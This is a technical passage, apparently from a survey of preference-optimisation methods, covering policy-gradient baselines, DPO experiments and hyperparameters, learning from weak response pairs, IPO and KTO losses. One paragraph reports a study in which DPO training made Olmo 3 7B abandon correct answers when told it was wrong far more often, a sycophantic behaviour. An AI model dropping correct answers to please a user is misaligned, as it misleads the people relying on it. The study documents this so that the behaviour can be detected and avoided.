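$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $R$ is the reward minus the KL penalty. The program samples a response and multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by $R$. The average over many samples points in the right direction, but single samples scatter widely around it. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this high variance a significant drawback of REINFORCE, the plainest method of this type. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from $R$. As *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains, this leaves the average unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response.

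The three-response example shows how much a baseline can matter. Suppose the policy stores one adjustable number for each response, and each response's probability is proportional to the exponential of its number. At the start of training, the KL penalty is zero and the true derivative of the objective with respect to B's number is 0.27. The table gives the standard deviation of an estimate of this derivative from a single sampled response.

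| Rewards of A, B and C | What changed | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 12, 10 | 10 added to every reward | 0.27 | 5.32 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Nothing | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| −0.1, 0.9, −1.1 | Average reward subtracted | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| −0.329, 0.671, −1.329 | $\beta\log Z$ subtracted | 0.27 | 0.17 |

All four sets of rewards belong to the same equivalence class and have the same optimal policy, but the first requires about 50 times as many samples as the second for an equally precise estimate.

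Rafailov and colleagues argued that unless the normalising term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is subtracted from the reward, the policy gradient "could have high variance", which would make learning unstable. PPO cannot compute this term exactly, so it uses a learned critic, which can be difficult to train. Others have subtracted the score of a human-written response, which is a single-sample estimate of the term. DPO's implicit reward has a partition function of 1, so its normalising term is zero and it needs no baseline.

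The algebra is sound, but it shows only what could happen, and Rafailov and colleagues did not measure gradient variance. PPO does have a baseline, so the practical issue is whether its critic is good enough. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested whether variance was the problem in *Back to Basics*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO and varied how far the advantage estimates relied on the critic's predictions. More reliance means less variance but more bias. The setting with the highest variance earned the most reward, and reward fell steadily as reliance on the critic increased.

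They attribute this to the starting point. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, whereas a simulated robot starts with a random policy. Clipping mattered little for the same reason. It affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it improved results slightly. In the robotics tests of Schulman and colleagues, removing it had ruined performance. REINFORCE with a simple baseline, the running average of all past rewards, had a win rate of 70.7% on Reddit summaries, compared with 67.6% for PPO. These runs show that a crude baseline can be enough, but they don't show that training can do without one, because all of them kept one. Newer methods such as GRPO also omit the critic, and use the average reward of several responses to the same prompt as the baseline.

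Reinforcement learning on preferences can still be hard to get right. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, found that methods that directly optimise the win rate, including the two-stage procedure, did worse in practice than their theory suggests. They blame optimisation difficulties and advise running such methods with several random seeds. This supports the view that the second stage is less dependable than a supervised loss, but it doesn't establish that a missing normalising term is the reason. DPO also needed some tuning, as it required low learning rates.

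### The 2023 experiments

Rafailov and colleagues compared results more than stability in their experiments. In their most controlled test, the policy, GPT-2 large, had to continue the first two to eight tokens of a film review in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to form six preference pairs from each set, or 150,000 in all.

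They then did 22 training runs across several methods, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and four different KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps they recorded the average true reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Plotting reward against KL divergence gives each method's frontier, the highest reward it reaches at each distance from the reference model. DPO's frontier was above PPO's at every distance. It was also above the frontier of a PPO version that used the classifier itself as its reward, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the gap. PPO optimised the shared objective less well, whether because of the algorithm or because of how they had tuned it. The classifier's labels contained no random disagreement, which makes this an easier test than one with real preferences.

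The summarisation experiment used the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and human comparisons of summaries collected by Stiennon and colleagues. GPT-4 judged each model's summaries against human-written ones. At a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most probable token, DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO 57%. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO could fall to the level of the base GPT-J, while DPO held up much better.

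Human judges also preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's, choosing them 58% of the time. The judges were volunteers, mostly Stanford students, and the summaries were sampled at a temperature of 0.25 for DPO and 0 for PPO. With 272 judgements, the margin of error is about six percentage points, and somewhat more in practice because two people judged most pairs. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but 47% when the prompt did not mention length. The human judges preferred the supervised model that PPO started from in 43% of its comparisons with PPO, so this PPO policy had not improved on it very much.

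A further test applied the same two policies to news articles without any new training. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did so 26% of the time at a temperature of 0. At a temperature of 0.25, the win rates were 31% and 23%. DPO therefore still did better than PPO on news articles, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabelled Reddit posts.

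The dialogue experiment had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a public PPO model trained on the same dialogue data, but found no prompt or temperature that made it beat the base model, Pythia 2.8B. In place of PPO, they sampled 128 responses to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO matched or beat this compute-heavy procedure. It was the only computationally efficient method whose responses improved on the preferred responses in the test data, again according to GPT-4. GPT-4 made some odd mistakes as a judge. In comparing two answers to "what is 7 plus 2", it rated the reference answer of 11 as accurate and rejected a rambling DPO response that had given nine.

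No model in these experiments had more than 6 billion parameters. The results made a good case that a single supervised loss could match the kind of reinforcement learning a small research group could run in 2023. They are weaker evidence that it could match well-tuned PPO, which has often reached higher peak performance in later comparisons.

### A smooth loss and the quality of responses

A DPO loss usually falls without the sudden collapses that can interrupt reinforcement learning, but a lower loss doesn't reliably mean better responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with seven values of $\beta$. The DPO loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly were both at most weakly related to the win rate.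 With weak KL penalties, most runs performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

Zhang and Ranganath prove that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a higher win rate. One reason is that the loss measures only the gap between two recorded responses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) notes that both can become less probable while the gap widens. The policy may also rarely generate anything like either response, so better predictions about the recorded pairs need not improve its own output.

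*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) reports that one of 16 DPO configurations for customer-service agents overfitted, and that its score on banking tasks fell to 0.01. The paper warns that a policy can reach a high margin while losing behaviour that was previously correct. Zhang and Ranganath recommend saving several versions of the policy during training and choosing between them by win rate, which means generating responses and having someone judge them.

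## Setting up a run: pairs, reference model and penalty strength

A DPO run has five steps:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers to get the starting policy and the reference model.
2. Collect or generate pairs of responses, and have people or another model mark the better one in each pair.
3. Run the reference model on both responses of every pair and store their log-probabilities.
4. Train the policy on the DPO loss, usually for one pass through the pairs or less.
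5. Sample responses from saved versions of the policy and keep the best version.

Step 3 saves memory. Because the reference model never changes, its log-probabilities can be computed once and stored, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory use by about half.

Step 5 takes more work than it may seem. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open models, evaluation used 10 to 20% of the compute budget while the team developed its 7-billion-parameter model. The team also found that scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points across repeated runs, so a one-point gain in a single run is weak evidence of improvement.

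### One pair by hand

Suppose the policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −42 and the dispreferred one −45, and the reference model gives them −43 and −44. The log-ratios are then $-42+43=1$ and $-45+44=-1$. With $\beta=0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, and the margin is 0.2.

The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.2)=-\log 0.550=0.598$, slightly below every pair's starting loss of 0.693. The pair's weight is $\sigma(-0.2)=0.45$, still nine-tenths of its initial value, although the policy has multiplied the probability of the preferred response by 2.7 and divided that of the dispreferred one by 2.7. With $\beta=0.5$, the same four log-probabilities give a margin of 1, a loss of 0.313 and a weight of 0.27.

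### Who writes the responses and who judges them

In the original procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the fine-tuned model writes both responses and people choose between them. The pairs then consist of text that the policy is likely to produce, and the reference model matches the data. The drawbacks are the cost of new human labels and the limited range of one model's answers. Public datasets avoid the labelling cost, but most of their responses come from other models.

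AI judges have largely replaced people in open training procedures. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how this worked for Tülu 3, a family of open models built on Llama 3. Its developers started from 271,000 prompts, generated responses with a pool of strong models and had GPT-4o score them. The scoring cost about $10,000. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response became the preferred one and a lower-scoring response became the dispreferred one. The pool included the model being trained, which Lambert says helps the loss act on the kind of text the policy writes.

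When an AI judge labels the pairs, the policy can learn the judge's biases from those labels. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists studies in which AI judges favoured longer answers, certain formatting, or text resembling their own.

### Learning from two weak responses

Geng and colleagues hypothesise that a pair can improve a policy even when neither response is better than what the policy already produces, provided that the difference between them points towards better answers.

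In a small test, DPO taught a model the direction of the difference between paired responses and pushed it far beyond both examples. Llama 3.2 3B wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per response. After supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. Reversing the pairs reduced the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it at 6.1.

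The loss itself explains why. Suppose one model, $C$, writes every preferred response and another, $R$, writes every dispreferred one. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, point out that the reward that best explains the labels is then $\log(p_C/p_R)$, the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models give a response. Substituting it into the formula for the optimal policy gives

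$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y\mid x)}{p_R(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A response gains probability if $C$ is more likely than $R$ to write it, however good or bad the two models are. At $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of their probabilities for the response is raised to the tenth power, so small differences between the models can have large effects.

Geng and colleagues then tried the idea at a realistic scale. They took Tülu 3's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, which averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, and trained it to prefer the responses of Qwen 2.5 3B to those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The 3B model averaged 57.5, about the same as the 8B model before this training. After training, the 8B model averaged 63.4, compared with 63.0 when trained on the original Tülu 3 pairs. The researchers used no judge and always counted the 3B model's response as preferred. This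 matched GPT-4o's choice 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave 62.9.

Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the average gap between the paired responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72B model and either the 32B or 14B model left the policy worse than before. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the policy's own, and both became less probable during training, so Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was unlearning good behaviour.

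They also prove a version of the hypothesis for a linear classifier, where each model is a vector and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true vector. Suppose a student has a cosine of 0.6 to the true vector, which makes it about 70% accurate, and two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.2, which make them about 60% and 56% accurate. Imitating either teacher could make the student worse. The preference update instead follows the difference between the teachers' vectors, which has a positive component along the true vector, $0.3-0.2=0.1$. The rest of the difference is error, but in high dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the student's own error for most pairs of teachers, so it does little harm unless training goes on too long. The proof uses a simpler loss than DPO's, without the weight or the reference model, so it helps explain why DPO can improve a student using weaker teachers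 but doesn't guarantee that it will.

The same formula has a weakness, because $p_C/p_R$ reflects every difference between the two models, including irrelevant ones. Curci and colleagues show that if the preferred model has a stylistic feature with frequency $p$ and the other has it with frequency $q$, a rule that uses only this feature identifies the preferred response with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|p-q|$. If bullet points appear in 80% of one model's responses and 30% of the other's, the rule is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two models does not reduce the rule's accuracy.

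In their experiments, such pairs did badly. Training OLMo 2 1B on its original data, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, raised its average over four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on data from single pairs of models lowered that score by 0.1 points on average. Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, gave better results than single pairs for three of the four policies tested, but much worse results than the judged data. The judged data also came from a different set of models, so the gap may not be due to the judge alone, and no policy had more than 8 billion parameters. The results still make a single fixed pair of models a risky default, even though it worked for Geng and colleagues.

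Blank and colleagues found a more worrying side effect in Olmo 3 7B. They asked the model factual questions it could answer correctly, then told it that it was wrong. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after DPO. Most of the increase came from pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. The larger Qwen model abandons correct answers 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels reduced it to 0.6%. Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem, because they contained no clear examples of the behaviour, but testing the two source models for unwanted behaviour beforehand might have.

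### When the reference model did not write the data

If the model that wrote the responses is available, it is the natural reference model. If it isn't, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference. This brings the reference closer to the distribution the data came from.

That step is sensible only when the preferred responses are good, because training on weak ones harms the model. Geng and colleagues filtered a public dataset to keep only responses from models weaker than Llama 3. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs, starting from the unchanged model, raised it to 64.5. When a fine-tuned model is already capable and the pairs come from weaker models, it is therefore better to start DPO from the unchanged model and accept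 the mismatch between it and the pairs.

### Penalty strength, learning rate and number of passes

Lambert notes that DPO cannot correct a badly chosen $\beta$ during a run, because the data and $\beta$ fix the optimum in advance. Reinforcement learning can measure the policy's divergence from the reference model on fresh samples and adjust the penalty during training. In DPO, the practical substitute is to train a model at each of several $\beta$ values and compare their samples.

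Published values of $\beta$ range from 0.01 to 5, but much of this range comes from two different forms of the loss. The standard form sums the log-ratio over all tokens of a response. The length-normalised form, described in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. In the hand-computed pair, if both responses have 50 tokens, a normalised $\beta$ of 5 gives the same margin as a standard $\beta$ of 0.1. If both have 500 tokens, the equivalent standard $\beta$ is 0.01. The original DPO objective is not length-normalised, although *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls it inherently so and used the normalised form in its own runs.

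The table lists the standard values from Rafailov and colleagues alongside those from *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers a family of Japanese models, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), which compared several values on three models.

| Source | Form of the loss | β | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Standard | 0.1, or 0.5 for summaries | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
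| *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | Standard | 0.5 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Standard | 0.01 to 0.3 tried | 1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| *Olmo 3* | Length-normalised | 5 | 7 × 10⁻⁸ to 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Learning rates vary much less than values of $\beta$, and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ would be well within the usual range for a first run. Most schedules begin with a short warm-up. Rafailov and colleagues raised the rate from zero over 150 steps with batches of 64 pairs. The LLM-jp-4 team raised it over the first 5% of steps, held it for the next 20% and then reduced it to zero.

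The Olmo 3 team made one pass through the data and tuned the number of pairs, because stopping early mattered for performance. Stopping early had also mattered in the weakly penalised runs on Reddit summaries.

Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, and the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across these subnetworks may also need to be switched off for DPO. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a first DPO run that converged normally but made the model less accurate, though the same procedure had caused no such loss in a dense model. The developers suspected the balancing mechanisms, which they had set for the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With these switched off, DPO improved the responses and preserved the model's reasoning.

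### Repeating the procedure with new responses

Ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so the policy gradually moves away from them. Iterated DPO trains in rounds. After each round, the current policy writes new responses to a set of prompts, a judge marks the better ones, the reference model scores the responses, and training continues on the new pairs. Online DPO does this for every batch, which in practice requires an automatic judge. Both methods need the extra compute for sampling that DPO was meant to avoid, but neither needs a critic.

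Each new round of training can keep the original reference model or replace it with the latest policy. If the reference stays the same, every round has the same optimum, and new data only improves the estimate of it. If the latest policy becomes the reference, the reward is applied again each round, so $T$ rounds have the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $T$. In the three-response example, with each round trained to the optimum, replacing the reference raises B's probability from 0.587 after one round to 0.922 after three and 0.989 after five.

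Keeping the original reference model across rounds limits the policy's total drift. Resetting it each round limits only the drift within that round, which lets the policy improve further when one round's penalty is too restrictive. The number of rounds then becomes part of the penalty setting, because each reset allows more total drift.

### How the choice of compared responses shapes the result

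If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, the optimum of DPO doesn't depend on which responses people compare, as long as every response appears. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, study what happens without that assumption. Their main results concern identity preference optimisation (IPO), a related loss with a simpler optimum:

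$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}$$

Here $w(y)$ is the average probability that $y$ beats a response drawn from the sampling distribution, which supplies the responses for comparison, so it depends on which responses $y$ is compared with. In DPO, $w(y)$ also determines the order of the implicit rewards, because at the minimum of the loss the policy's predicted win rate for each response against those sampled responses equals the observed win rate.

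Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in 55% of comparisons and response 3 in 60%, while response 2 beats response 3 in 95%. Response 1 wins most comparisons against each of the others, but if all three are sampled equally, response 2 has the higher average win rate, 0.633 against 0.550, because it beats response 3 so often. If the sampling probabilities are 45%, 45% and 10%, response 1 comes first, with 0.533 against 0.523. Chen and colleagues prove that for each pattern of preferences with such an all-round winner, some sampling distribution ranks it first, but no single distribution does so for every pattern. The distribution used in their proof samples the better responses more often, as a well-trained model tends to do.

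Sampling from better responses also has a drawback, because it makes the IPO policy concentrate on fewer answers. Good responses all beat poor ones almost every time, so their average win rates differ little when most opponents are poor and more when opponents are strong. Chen and colleagues find a similar concentration in DPO, though it disappears if the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly.

In iterated training, these effects carry over into later rounds. Chen and colleagues vary the share of responses that come from the current policy and how far the reference model follows it. When preferences form a cycle, the policy can circle indefinitely. In the earlier example, three people's pooled majorities of two to one form such a cycle. With IPO at $\beta=0.1$ and all responses from the current policy, Chen and colleagues' condition implies instability once the reference moves more than about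 27% of the way towards the policy in each round. Fully resetting the reference to the current policy each round is unstable for any such cycle. When preferences follow a consistent order, a full reset makes the policy collapse onto the top response.

Chen and colleagues tested this with tables of preferences among four responses, built from human ratings in a public dataset. Stronger resets and weaker penalties produced larger oscillations in the 118 cyclic tables and less varied policies in the 4,924 consistently ordered ones. The researchers applied the update formula directly, without training a language model, and created the cycles by choosing a rating criterion at random for each pair. It is therefore unclear how often real runs oscillate. Still, the practical advice of keeping part of the original reference and mixing in some responses from a fixed source is easy to follow.

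### Recent models that use DPO, and one that does not

In most of the recent open models that use it, DPO comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

| Model | Stages after pretraining | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Pool of models, GPT-4o as judge |
| SmolLM3 | Fine-tuning, DPO | Stronger over weaker model, with reasoning |
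| Olmo 3 Think | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with reasoning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 125,000 larger-over-smaller pairs, 125,000 judged by GPT-4.1, 10,000 from longer conversations |
| Mellum 2 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | None |

The Olmo 3 team chose larger-over-smaller pairs for its Think models partly because few open models that show their reasoning were available for a judged pool. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* describes reusing the same pairs. Lambert adds the examples of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which combined DPO with a classification loss, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which used length-normalised DPO on partly refreshed data before reinforcement learning.

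For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition from 66.2 to 70.7, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 72.5. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, DPO raised the score from 75.8 to 81.9, and reinforcement learning to 83.5. DPO made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions (83.9 to 80.6 on IFEval), but reinforcement learning then raised that score to 89.0. The team found that reinforcement learning achieved more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning. For the successor model, Olmo 3.1 Think, they extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps. The AIME score rose to 78.1, but the AlpacaEval chat score, which DPO had raised from 69.1 to 78.6, fell back to 69.1.

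JetBrains trained Mellum 2, a 12-billion-parameter coding model, without preference pairs. In *Mellum 2 Technical Report*, Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues (2026) describe supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on about 260,000 prompts covering code, mathematics, tool use and other tasks. For realistic coding tasks, the reward is the share of tests that the model's code passes. They say they need no learned reward model, whose errors might dominate training, because a program can check every answer. They also leave out the KL penalty, as have several other recent open projects.

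This is a good argument against the two-stage procedure but a weaker one against DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model either. The stronger argument for Mellum 2's approach is that passing tests is close to what its users want from code. The approach requires far more infrastructure than DPO, including separate computers to generate responses and services to check them. One of these services is an AI judge for free-form answers, so part of the reward still comes from a model.

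## Choosing the loss

The DPO loss applies the logistic function to the margin because the Bradley–Terry model does, but other functions also work. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat reward modelling as a classification problem in which the difference between two scores predicts which response a labeller will choose. Statisticians already have many losses for such problems. Replacing the difference in scores with the margin $u$ turns any of them into a loss for the policy:

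$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\big[g(u)\big],\qquad u=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The function $g$ must be convex and slope downwards at $u=0$, so that the first updates favour the preferred response. The logistic function gives DPO, a squared function gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and a hinge function gives a version of SLiC-HF. The table shows each loss at a margin of 0.2, the value for the pair in the earlier worked example. The "push", $-g'(u)$, is how strongly an update widens the margin.

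| Method | $g(u)$ | Loss at 0.2 | Push at −2 | Push at 0.2 | Push at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-u})$ | 0.598 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | 0.64 | 6 | 1.6 | −4 |
| SLiC-HF, hinge form | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The three loss values are not comparable, since multiplying a loss by a positive constant changes its value but not where its minimum lies. The shapes of the losses matter more than their values. The DPO loss always pushes the margin up, but less strongly as the margin grows. The hinge loss pushes it up with constant strength until it reaches 1 and then stops, while the squared loss pushes it back down once it passes 1.

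The losses also respond differently to disagreement. Suppose many people judge the same pair. The margin that minimises each loss depends on the share who prefer the first response:

| Share preferring the first response | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 73.1% | 1 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 or more |

The logistic loss sets the margin to the log-odds of the majority choice, and the squared loss makes it proportional to the majority's lead. With the hinge loss, the margin depends only on which side has the majority, so a 55% majority gives the same margin as a 73% one.

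Tang and colleagues prove that minimising any loss of this form gives the same policy as fitting a reward model with the same $g$ and then finding the best policy for that reward under the KL penalty. The three losses in the table therefore all follow from the KL-penalised objective, but differ in the reward they fit to the labels. The proof applies to the exact minimum, which real training runs seldom reach.

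SLiC-HF did not start out in this form. Its original loss, as Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) write it in *SimPO*, consists of the ranking and imitation terms described earlier:

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In the hand-worked pair, the reference model already gives the preferred response a lead of 1 (−43 against −44), so with $\delta=1$ the ranking term is zero before training starts and only the imitation term has any effect. The hinge version in the table measures the lead relative to the reference model, so the same pair starts with a loss of 1. The original SLiC-HF loss was chosen directly rather than derived from a penalised reward. Only the later version, which *BPO* (2024) and *Cal-DPO* (2024) also use, fits that derivation.

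### IPO and unanimous preferences

IPO starts from the "no limit" entry in the table. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers a response that people always prefer to another. The Bradley–Terry model gives that preference a probability of 1 only if the reward gap is infinite. Dividing an infinite gap by $\beta$ leaves it infinite, so the KL penalty, however large its weight $\beta$, can't keep the optimal policy from giving the losing response zero probability.

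In small datasets, preferences often look unanimous when they aren't. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, giving an observed preference rate of 100%. With only one label per pair, every recorded preference looks unanimous.

The two-stage procedure has the same optimum in theory, but Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise. They acknowledge that stopping training early can also limit the problem, but they wanted an objective whose optimum stays near the reference model when the penalty is strong.

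They start from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies responses for comparison, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. Setting $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$ recovers the objective of DPO and the two-stage procedure. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ are $r(x,y)-r(x,y')$. Averaging over $y'$ gives the reward of $y$ minus a constant that does not affect the optimum.

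Log-odds heavily weight preferences that are already strong. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. Azar and colleagues instead set $\Psi(q)=q$, the identity function that gives IPO its name. The quantity to maximise is then $w(y)$, the average win probability against responses from $\mu$. Since $w$ lies between 0 and 1, its values for any two responses differ by at most 1, so the penalty is always weighed against a finite difference.

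### From win probability to a squared loss

The formula for the optimal policy applies to any reward, including $w$. For two responses, let $\Delta$ be the difference between their log-ratios, so that the margin is $\beta\Delta$. At the optimum,

$$\Delta^*(y,y')=\frac{w(y)-w(y')}{\beta}$$

A policy can therefore be trained by least squares, with the right-hand side as the target for $\Delta$. The difficulty is that nobody knows $w$. Azar and colleagues show that a single label can replace it. Let $I$ be 1 if the labeller chose $y$ and 0 otherwise. Then minimising

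$$\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\mu}\big[(\Delta-I/\beta)^2\big]$$

gives the same policy. When the square is expanded, labels interact with the policy only through the product of $\Delta$ and $I$. Since $\Delta$ is one term for $y$ minus another for $y'$, averaging each term over all possible opponents turns the labels into win probabilities.

Each label counts twice, once as $(y_w,y_l)$ with $I=1$ and once as $(y_l,y_w)$ with $I=0$. Averaging the two squares gives

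$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\tfrac{1}{4\beta^2}$$

The last term is constant, which leaves the IPO loss, a squared distance from the finite target $1/(2\beta)$.

Replacing $w$ with a label is valid only if both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. This condition fails if a larger model always writes the preferred response and a smaller one the dispreferred response, so the link between IPO and average win probability no longer holds on such data. The loss has a unique minimum only if $\mu$ covers every response that the reference model can produce. If labellers compare only two of three possible responses, the loss determines the ratio of those two responses' probabilities but not the probability of the third.

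Published versions of the loss use different scales. Azar and colleagues use $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) uses $(\beta\Delta-\frac12)^2$, and Tang and colleagues use $(\beta\Delta-1)^2$. The first two are minimised at the same $\Delta$, because the second is the first multiplied by $\beta^2$. Tang and colleagues' target for $\Delta$ is twice as large, so their $\beta$ is equivalent to half that value in the other two forms. For the hand-worked pair, with $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=2$, the three losses are 9, 0.09 and 0.64. A value of $\beta$ copied from one implementation to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of two, and a reported loss is hard to interpret without its formula.

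### What IPO gains and costs

Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which a reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5 and people always prefer the first. DPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of 1 at every $\beta$. IPO's gives it $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.993 at $\beta=0.1$, 0.622 at $\beta=1$ and 0.512 at $\beta=10$. They also trained small policies over three responses for 18,000 steps, using one label per pair. When the labels ranked the responses consistently, DPO put all its probability on the top response at every penalty strength, whereas IPO stayed near the reference model when the penalty was strong. These tests confirm the algebra but involve no language model.

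The same $\beta$ is a much stronger penalty in IPO than in DPO, so comparing the methods at equal $\beta$ does not compare them at equal penalty strength. In the running example, responses A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0, and their average win probabilities are 0.5, 0.704 and 0.296 if $\mu$ samples all three equally. At $\beta=1$, IPO's optimal probabilities are 0.485, 0.357 and 0.158, almost the same as DPO's at $\beta=5$. For small reward differences, IPO matches DPO with a $\beta$ four times as large, because the logistic function has a slope of one quarter at zero.

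When each pair has one label, IPO also has the drawback of setting the same target for a slight preference and an overwhelming one. It relies on the network to average over similar pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels and for training that makes several passes through the data. The recommendation for several passes follows from the finite target. The one for noisy labels needs some care, because the squared loss pushes a badly ordered pair harder the further it is from the target. At a margin of −2, the push is three times its starting value, compared with 1.8 times for DPO, so a mislabelled pair can have more influence under IPO.

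### KTO: one response at a time

DPO and IPO both need two responses to the same prompt, but products more often collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed Kahneman–Tversky optimisation for this kind of data. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. In that theory, people value an outcome relative to a reference point, feel losses more sharply than gains, and become less sensitive to changes as the outcome moves further from the reference point.

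The loss for one response is

$$\ell(x,y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)-z)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(z-r_\theta(x,y))\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward and $z$, the reference point, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. This is the average implicit reward of the policy's own responses. A good response has to rise above that average, and a policy that raises the implicit rewards of all its responses gains nothing, because $z$ rises too. The numbers $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the importance of the two kinds of response.

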